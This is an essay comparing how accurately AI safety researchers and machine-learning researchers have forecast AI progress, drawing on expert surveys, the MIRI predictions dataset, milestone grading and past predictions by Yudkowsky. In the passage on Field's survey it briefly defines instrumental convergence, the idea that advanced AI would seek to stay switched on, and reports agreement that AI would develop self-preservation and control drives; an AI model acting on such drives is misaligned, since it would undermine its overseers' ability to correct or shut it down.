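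Taking an outcome seriously can also lead people to overestimate its probability, which can worsen their Brier score more than dismissing the outcome would. Suppose the true chance of some dramatic event is 10%. Compared with a forecaster who states 10%, one who states 0% has an expected score that is worse by (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01, and one who states 50% has an expected score that is worse by (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. For a government making plans, dismissing a 10% chance of disaster may still be the worse mistake, even though 0% is a more accurate forecast than 50%.

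The difference between the groups had also narrowed by 2023, and it is hard to argue that machine-learning researchers as a group refuse to think about extreme outcomes. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median respondent also thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. In this scenario, AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Only 15% of those invited took part, but the invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views on it.

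Finally, safety researchers may predict better because they are less tied to any one technique. Someone who has spent fifteen years on a method has reasons to believe it will lead to human-level AI, and to underrate its rivals. Safety researchers lose less by switching. But Hinton had a large career interest in neural networks and was right about them, while Yudkowsky had none and thought they had lost out to other methods. Commitment to a technique often comes with detailed knowledge of it. Safety researchers also have technical commitments of their own. Someone who studies how language models work internally has an interest in human-level AI being a language model, because otherwise much of their work may not carry over.

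### The case against

Safety researchers might predict worse, especially over short ranges, because they know less about how AI systems work in practice. This concern applies strongly to people who write about strategy, but much less to those at METR or Redwood Research, who constantly run experiments on current models.

Hands-on work may also affect what people expect further ahead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) recounts two approaches to AI risk that Steinhardt distinguished in 2022. People who take the "engineering" approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, but they risk staying anchored to the present. People who take the "philosophy" approach reason about very advanced systems, allowing thought experiments that would be implausible with today's, but they risk leaving out a detail that changes the answer.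 Many safety researchers started with the philosophy approach, so they were well placed to foresee that AI might become very powerful but had less basis for predicting which methods would make it so.

A second worry is that safety researchers mostly read each other's work. Transformer describes safety researchers who live together, date each other and work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many publish on LessWrong, an online forum, instead of at peer-reviewed conferences. When Krueger asked why, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety kept reinventing existing methods.

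None of this directly measures forecasting, and Transformer didn't compare anyone's predictions. Publishing quickly also has a benefit, since the fastest conferences take about three months and an argument about current models may be out of date by then. Safety researchers also disagree with one another a great deal. Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method, and the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were divided over whether human-level AI would resemble a language model. Insularity is more likely to protect assumptions nearly everyone in the community shares, such as the belief that human-level AI would transform the world soon after arriving.

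Money and status give safety researchers a reason to favour early dates. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A researcher who concluded that this transition was a century away would weaken the case for their own grant. Safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) told students at Stanford, in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, that AI safety would not be important if AI were 500 years away and some other world-changing technology were due in 20 years.

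However, an earlier date would have raised more alarm than the median of about 2050 that Cotra gave Open Philanthropy. An interest in urgency probably affects which people get attention more than it affects what a careful researcher writes down, since someone who predicts human-level AI in three years makes a better headline than someone who predicts it in forty.

### Copying the forecasts of a few people

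A community can also look more certain than it should if most of its members take their forecasts from the same few people. In *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and McCaffary asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to rank the three people whose views on timelines they deferred to most. The 91 people who answered in October 2022 named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

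Anyone could take the survey, and not all forum users are safety researchers, so it is only a rough guide to the profession. The many respondents who named themselves may have overstated their independence. One reader suggested that people dislike admitting, even anonymously, that they have no view of their own.

People can find it hard to notice when they are deferring. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, advised people without time to form their own view to name their source instead of just giving a date. A commenter on Clarke's post added that someone who hears technical reasons for a date may think they are responding to the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to often doing this. Shlegeris told the Stanford students that he wanted to know what Christiano believed even without knowing Christiano's reasons, but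 he also advised them to listen for individual arguments and judge each separately.

Deferring is often sensible for an individual, because a person who copies a better forecaster becomes more accurate. The cost falls on anyone who counts the copies as separate evidence. Suppose 90 forecasters are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of 0.5. If *σ*² is the variance of one forecaster's error, the variance of the error in their average is

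*σ*² × (1 + 89 × 0.5) / 90 ≈ 0.51*σ*²

This is almost the same as for the average of two independent forecasters. People who took their date from Cotra in 2020 also took her low figure for algorithmic progress, whether or not they had heard of it. Some forecasters try to limit the problem. *Broad timelines* gives probabilities close to the writer's own view, before adjusting for what other people think, to avoid "deference cascades". It adds that the writer's own view is hard to separate from other people's, because it comes from talking to many people.

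Machine-learning researchers can copy each other too, but safety researchers are more vulnerable to this because there are few of them and most have met the people they defer to.

### Pressures on machine-learning researchers

The people who build AI systems also have biases, and one comes from specialisation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Field quotes, points out that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in the others. An expert on image recognition may have no better idea than a well-read outsider of how soon language models will be able to do scientific research. His point was about AI safety, but it applies at least as well to forecasts of human-level AI, because human-level AI would have to combine abilities from many branches.

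Specialists may also overrate the difficulty of work they know well, because they see the hard parts of their own job more clearly than those of other people's. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over completely. The largest category of answers was computer and mathematical jobs, which includes the respondents' own. They may have had good reasons, for instance that AI research would have to continue until everything else was automated.

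Hype pushes public predictions the other way, because a company raising money has an interest in promising powerful AI soon. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Hype affects what companies publish more than what their researchers privately believe, so it should bias an anonymous survey less than press interviews.

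People may also be reluctant to see their own work as dangerous, and may avoid the thought by believing that dangerous systems are far off. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, about 55% of those asked said that concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely or to a large extent the result of misunderstandings of AI research. This could reflect defensiveness or a fair judgement of what the public believes. But 70% of those asked in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is evidence against general denial.

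These pressures push in different directions, so we cannot tell from them alone whether machine-learning researchers' forecasts will be too early or too late.

### How selection can move a group's forecast

People who already expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to go into safety. This selection effect could make safety researchers expect it much earlier than other people do, even if they know nothing that the others don't.

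Imagine a large group of people whose median date for human-level AI is 2060. Their forecasts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 years, so about two-thirds of them name a date between 2045 and 2075. Now suppose that the tenth of the group with the earliest dates go into AI safety. They are everybody whose date is before about 2041. The median of this tenth is the 5th percentile of the whole group, which lies 1.645 standard deviations below the middle:

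1.645 × 15 ≈ 25 years

The new safety researchers have a median forecast of about 2035, though none of them has changed their mind or read a paper. If the quarter with the earliest forecasts had joined, the gap would be 17 years. If the earliest half had joined, it would be 10 years.

Career choices also depend on other things, such as friends, money and available jobs. Suppose the correlation between expecting AI early and being inclined to join the safety field were 0.5 instead of perfect. If the most inclined tenth joined, their average forecast would still be about 13 years earlier than the whole group's. Even weak self-selection can therefore produce a gap that looks like a serious disagreement among experts.

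AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* and applies it to AI researchers too, since people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field. To reduce this bias, 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* asking a wide group of AI researchers instead of only those trying to build human-level AI. This cannot remove the bias, because the wide group also chose to work on AI.

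AI Impacts expects most of the selection bias to be in the small group that people choose to join. In the example with perfect sorting, the average date predicted by the 10% who join AI safety is 26 years earlier than the whole group's, while the average for the 90% who stay outside is only about three years later. If the whole group was right on average, the outsiders' forecast is much more accurate.

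People who expect human-level AI early may be more likely to become safety researchers. This selection wouldn't necessarily make safety researchers' predictions worse, because the whole group they are drawn from may not be right on average. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, safety researchers who expected it around then will look insightful even if they were only lucky. Selection can also bring together people who know more, if they expect AI early because they have noticed something important. The date of one event isn't enough to tell luck from insight. Comparing what people predicted before and after they joined the field would be more informative, as would testing them on questions that had no influence on their choice of career, such as next year's score on an obscure benchmark.

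### MIRI's collection of past predictions

The largest early attempt to compare groups of forecasters used a dataset that MIRI commissioned. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range.

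Armstrong and Sotala reported that the 62 predictions from experts looked almost identical to the 33 from non-experts. In each set, a little over a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Many of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had done the same. They concluded that expertise added nothing to a prediction of when AI would arrive. A popular explanation for choosing a date about twenty years away is that it makes a researcher's work look relevant but won't embarrass them during their career.

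The comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column called "expert authority", one of eight describing how people reached their predictions, and exactly 62 entries had that label. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

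Both authors accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) replied that the rest of the case against expert timelines was unaffected, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave little reason to expect skill at this task. He is right that these points don't depend on the spreadsheet, but they suggest only that all the groups predict badly. The mistaken finding had seemed to show that they predict equally badly.

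The episode is also relevant to the charge that the safety community is insular. People in that community published evidence that discredited timeline forecasts, including their own side's. They also made the data public, which let another member of the community find the mistake, although this took four years.

AI Impacts then sorted the predictors by what they worked on. One category was researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and another was everyone else in AI. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and data that looked biased, which left 65 predictions. For each one, AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Armstrong separately calculated how far in the future each group's predictions were.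 His percentages appear to include predictions from before 2000.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart, but *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, shows that the gap depends on which members of each group are compared. The most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates only about five years earlier than the most optimistic AI researchers did, but the gap among the least optimistic was at least 60 years.

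With 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, a few unusual predictions could change these figures a lot. The predictions were also made over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had simply made theirs earlier. Recording what a statement implies can also mislead, because someone who expects human-level AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 will appear in the dataset as predicting 2060.

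People also choose whether to make a public prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so someone collecting predictions will miss the others. Surveys, which ask everybody, gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people. But the choice to publish probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. In one set of interviews, the median prediction was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers. That difference is even larger, but the dataset also included those interviews, so they aren't independent evidence.

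The dataset doesn't separate safety researchers from machine-learning researchers, which is its most serious limit for comparing them. Its AGI researchers were mostly trying to build general AI, and many had no particular interest in safety. The dataset is better evidence about selection. Within a single field, people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it about two decades sooner than people who hadn't, and selection alone could produce a gap that large. AI Impacts thought some bias was likely but could not rule out that the AGI researchers knew more. The AGI researchers' median date is still seven years away.

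### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field's survey asked more directly whether AI experts know the arguments that safety researchers rely on. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety concepts was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

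Field's detailed results show that 21% of experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research.

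That may be true of opinions about risk, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are poor at forecasting capabilities. Instrumental convergence concerns what an advanced AI would do, not when somebody will build one, so a person could predict next year's time horizons very accurately without having heard of it. The survey also didn't ask for any forecast that Field could score.

Recognising a term is a poor test of understanding. Another of the concepts was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's phrase for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 8% knew it well or fairly well, which mostly reflects how few of them had read Yudkowsky. Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, so some evidently held a similar view without knowing the name. Participants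 also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one might expect a larger effect if ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement.

Safety researchers had a smaller gap, being slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, especially Markov random fields (a way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on each other). This is also weak evidence of poor forecasting, since the leading AI systems of recent years don't depend on Markov random fields. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Probably only seven of them answered the opinion questions, because their average answers all match whole numbers of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also supported Field's research.

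The survey asked participants for one opinion about the technical route: how strongly they agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. If current methods do produce AGI, the safety researchers will have been closer on a technical question, where machine-learning researchers should have had the advantage. But the safety researchers were only seven people from one programme, a very small sample. The claim also has no deadline, so the academics can't be shown to be right until somebody reaches AGI by another route.

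## How accurate have machine-learning researchers' forecasts been?

Machine-learning researchers have also made thousands of forecasts with dates in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Some of those dates have passed.

### The four surveys

For each survey, Grace and her colleagues emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. Some safety researchers publish at these venues, but most authors there don't specialise in safety, so the results are a reasonable guide to what machine-learning researchers in general expect. Because anyone with a recent paper qualified, the results are a poorer guide to the views of thoughtful machine-learning researchers.

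Respondents to the fourth survey answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
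|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and her colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. AI Impacts first reported the forecast date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and later corrected it by a year.

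The dates in the table come from an average of all respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The method affects the dates most when opinions vary widely. In the 2016 survey, the averaged curve for full automation reached 50% after 122 years, whereas the median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was 100 years.

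Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet the same researchers' forecasts for the 32 particular tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. One reasonable explanation is that ChatGPT showed that one system could do many unrelated things, which is better evidence about when a machine will do everything than about when one will fold laundry. But the large shift in the HLMI date may also reflect the attention AI was getting in 2023.

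The falling response rate is a concern. For the fourth survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. An organiser of the 2022 survey acknowledged in the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* that the team had no data on selection bias. In 2023, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but people with the same job and nationality can still differ in how much they care about the subject. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth survey, because those companies publish less than they used to. The 2042 forecast was also more than 18 months old when it was published, so respondents had not seen any models from 2025 or 2026 when they made it.

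### Tasks and occupations

Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task. But respondents have put it much later in every survey. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants received the HLMI question and others the question about full automation. The gap therefore doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves. In 2023 the first question received 1,714 answers and the second 774. Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views beforehand. The gap must come from the questions themselves or from what respondents read just before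 them.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told not to. In the questions about occupations, people also first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all jobs. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery first may well have made them more cautious about that date.

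If that last explanation is right, thinking about examples for a few minutes can move the average forecast by decades. It isn't obvious which answer to prefer, because the examples may have reminded people of real obstacles or made them dwell on the hardest cases. Writers can use the same survey to argue that machine-learning researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon, by citing 2042, or that they don't, by citing 2098.

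A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. A person with a definite view would give matching answers to both questions, but in 2023 the answers to the first implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the answers to the second implied 34 years. Grace and her colleagues gave the two methods equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

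In *Through a Glass Darkly*, his 2023 article on the surveys for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander concluded that many respondents had no worked-out opinion and made one up on the spot. He pointed out that many of them had written a new computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have considered the question before. This seems right for the group as a whole, although some respondents could have had firm views that don't show in the averages. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. In 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and it is hard to see what they could have known about AI that the others didn't.

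The trend across surveys is more trustworthy than any single date because each survey used the same mixture of question wordings. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Machine-learning researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, though the surveys can't establish exactly when they expect it.

### How the 2016 panel did

No one can yet score a forecast of HLMI, but the surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023, relying partly on three judges. For each milestone, he compared the year AI first reached it with the median year respondents had given for a 50% chance. A selection follows.

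| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Alexander's grading in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Reached 2019 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | Reached 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached 2023 |
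| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Reached 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Reached 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not reached |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 panel. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six came later, so the forecasts were not systematically early or late. Only one result fell outside the range between the panel's 10% and 90% dates. AI had not mastered Angry Birds by the date when respondents were 90% sure it would have. He found the history essay milestone especially striking, since few people outside the field would have guessed 2023.

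His table suggests a slightly less favorable total. It does show six early milestones, but eight late ones. AI had reached three of the late ones after the median date and had not reached the other five. He may have counted the narrowest misses as on time. His table for the 2022 panel lists two of the early milestones, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as unreached. Without those two, the result is four early and eight late.

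Counting early and late arrivals is also an awkward way to grade forecasts before all the dates have passed, because in 2023 a milestone forecast for 2026 could already be early but couldn't yet be late. Grouping the milestones by the panel's forecast date is fairer.

Nine milestones had median dates of 2022 or earlier. If the medians were sound, AI should have reached about half of them on time, but it reached only one, poker. Three more came within about a year after their dates, and the other five had not happened by 2023. The panel was too optimistic about the milestones it expected soonest.

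The panel did better on milestones that it put ten years away. Fifteen had a median date of 2026, and AI had reached six of these by the end of 2022. Good forecasts would produce roughly this result, because a milestone with an even chance of being reached by 2026 also has a fair chance of being reached four years sooner. The other nine fall due this year. They include assembling any Lego set, beating the best humans in a 5-kilometre race and composing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. If AI reaches just two more by December, it will have reached about half of the fifteen on time, as the panel's forecasts implied.

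### How the 2022 panel did

The second panel looks much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median dates and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside the panel's 90% confidence intervals, but a range from the 10% date to the 90% date is an 80% interval.

The earliest median date that the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have arrived late by 2023, and the lack of late arrivals is not evidence either way. The eight very early arrivals are forecasting failures, though of two different kinds.

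AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median respondent predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in five years. The other two were sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple algorithms in Python. Grace had kept all three in the survey so that it would match the one from 2016.

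Respondents may have made these errors because they assumed nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and concluded that the question must mean something harder. Alexander tested this explanation with five other milestones, which AI reached only when OpenAI released ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed. Respondents could not have misread those questions for the same reason, but their median forecasts were still between four and ten years. The survey's definition of "feasible" makes these errors worse, because it counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. OpenAI has said that the models behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, so all five tasks were probably already feasible at the time of the survey.

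Few respondents outside OpenAI could have known that. Many may not have followed poker programs either, because they worked on other things. In the 2023 survey each respondent considered four randomly chosen tasks, so a specialist in medical images might have had to forecast robot runners and pop songs. Such a survey tests researchers' general knowledge of AI more than their knowledge of their own subject.

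The number of misses also overstates how often the panel was wrong. Excluding the three milestones that AI had already reached leaves 29. If the panel were well calibrated, AI would reach about three of those before their 10% dates. It reached at least five within about a year, but nearly all of them came from one product, ChatGPT, so they amount to little more than one mistake.

Alexander's most damaging statistic is the correlation between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it actually did. The correlation was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, and it doesn't depend on the overall pace of AI. Respondents could be wrong about that pace because of investment, which isn't their field, but they are supposed to be good at knowing which tasks are hard for a machine. They expected AI to master Angry Birds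 first, but it had still not done so.

### A fixed distance from the present

The two panels answered the same questions and came from the same conferences, so it is odd that one did so much better. Alexander suggests that people may not have been predicting a date but choosing a length of time that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for something easy, ten for something harder and fifty for something very hard. He relates this to Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. An answer of "six years" means 2022 if given in 2016, and 2028 if given in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the earlier answer is off by one year and the later one by five, though both came from the same reasoning.

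He could test the idea because the two surveys were six years apart. If respondents had a particular date in mind and learned nothing new, their forecasts should have stayed the same, but if they only thought of a milestone as a certain number of years away, every date should have moved six years later. The median shift across the 32 milestones was three years, halfway between the two.

His tables further support the idea. The median forecast was exactly five or ten years away for 18 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and for 22 of them in 2022. For five milestones, the forecast stayed at the same round number of years away, so the predicted date moved back six years. For eight others, it went from ten years away to five, which moved the date only from 2026 to 2027. A median shift of three years can suggest that the dates all moved by about the same amount, when many of the forecasts had switched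 between round numbers or stayed at the same one.

However, some of the movement was justified. By the summer of 2022, AI had not reached six milestones whose median dates had already passed, so any sensible forecaster would have moved those dates later. Across the other 26 milestones, the median movement was only a year and a half.

The idea also fails for HLMI. If respondents always placed it 45 years away, their forecast would have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in 2022 and 2069 in 2024. Instead, it was 2060 in 2022 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts for the individual tasks also moved slightly earlier from 2022 to 2023. Respondents do seem to choose round numbers when they have little evidence, but they also choose smaller numbers after seeing AI improve. The 2016 panel's good results on ten-year milestones may be partly luck, as Alexander suspects, since "ten years" happened to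 be a decent guess in 2016 for many things that sounded moderately hard.

### Mathematics since 2023

The 2016 panel's largest errors did not show up in Alexander's grading because AI had not yet reached the relevant milestones in 2023. Of the 32 milestones, the panel expected two mathematical ones to come last. It predicted that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates, by 2051, and prove theorems worthy of top journals by 2066.

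AI has very probably reached the first. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human competitor had scored 90. The margin is large, but a strict judge might want an official result, since DeepSeek reported the score itself and the model didn't sit the exam alongside the students. The 2016 panel was wrong by about 26 years and the 2022 panel by about two.

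The evidence on theorems is newer and less settled. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported that there were 722 manuscripts, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

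A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but the milestone also requires the theorem to be as difficult as those in top journals. Editors and referees normally judge that, often taking a year or more, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. The milestone doesn't require most of the 722 manuscripts to be good enough, so if referees accept a few of them, AI will have reached it about 40 years before the 2016 panel's date and 11 years before the 2022 panel's. Respondents in 2023 expected such theorems in 2045, so they did no better than the 2022 panel, although the two panels' figures come from slightly different methods.

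These results change the comparison between the panels. The 2022 panel, which did so badly on chatbots, moved the forecast for the Putnam 24 years earlier and the forecast for the theorems 29 years earlier. Alexander warned that these two changes and a third outlier were distorting his average of the movement between the surveys, but these two now look like the panel's most useful corrections.

Mathematics also makes the 2016 panel's judgment of which tasks are hard for AI look worse. The panel expected AI to fold laundry decades before it could compete with the best young mathematicians. That order is natural for anyone who judges difficulty by human standards, because people learn to fold laundry as children and few ever learn to prove a new theorem. Machine-learning researchers might have known better, because roboticists have remarked since the 1980s that many skills people learn as children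 are harder for machines than skills they learn as adults.

### Respondents who had thought about the question

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much they had thought about when HLMI, or something like it, would be developed. This question offers a way to identify the researchers who had thought about it most. The published HLMI dates of 2061 and 2042 pool the forecasts of all respondents, regardless of how much thought they had given the subject.

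Comparing the dates given by the two kinds of respondent would not show who was more accurate, because HLMI has not arrived. If those who had thought more about it gave earlier dates, that might only reflect another selection effect. Respondents also rate their own thoughtfulness, so someone who has read two articles may report having thought "a lot".

The gap between the two HLMI wordings would be more informative. If prior thought gives people settled views, the respondents who have thought most should give nearly the same date whether they are asked for a year or a probability. If their answers also differ by 17 years, their thinking has not produced a definite forecast. This test can be done before HLMI arrives because it requires only the survey responses, and AI Impacts has published anonymised responses from 2023.

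Testing accuracy would require using the milestone forecasts. Each task in the 2023 survey received about 250 estimates. If one respondent in ten had thought a great deal about HLMI, each task would have about 25 estimates from this group, enough to detect a large difference in skill but not a small one. Years of thinking about HLMI also might not help anyone predict AI progress on tasks such as poker or laundry.

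Experience in the field is a poor substitute for prior thought. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so about half had not worked in it long enough to see whether a ten-year forecast of their own was right.

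## How accurate have safety researchers' forecasts been?

No survey of comparable size has collected milestone forecasts from safety researchers. Their record consists mostly of predictions that individuals published under their own names, often in blog posts. These predictions usually include more reasoning than survey answers, but they are much less representative.

### Yudkowsky's predictions

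After Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel listed six cases in which Yudkowsky seemed wrong or overconfident, and acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them.

Two of the forecasts were clearly wrong. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning building machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he thought his small team at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, would build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

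Several commenters thought it unfair to count predictions Yudkowsky made when he was so young. He was about 20 in 1999, and one commenter believed he had first written the nanotechnology passage at about 17. He has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about ten years, so the episode is more informative than a bad school essay.

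Garfinkel is right that a forecast stays wrong after its author disowns it. But these two failed forecasts are weak evidence about safety researchers, because Yudkowsky was trying to build AI when he made them. The institute's original purpose was to build superhuman AI before anybody built dangerous nanotechnology.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, by then a safety researcher, debated the economist Robin Hanson about how human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would add a few deep insights to published research and write a program that ran on modest hardware. The program would then improve itself until it far surpassed people. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and the amount of knowledge an AI would need.

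Hanson was much closer on both points. The leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data and take vast computing power to train. AI also became a large industry before it reached human level, which doesn't fit the basement story.

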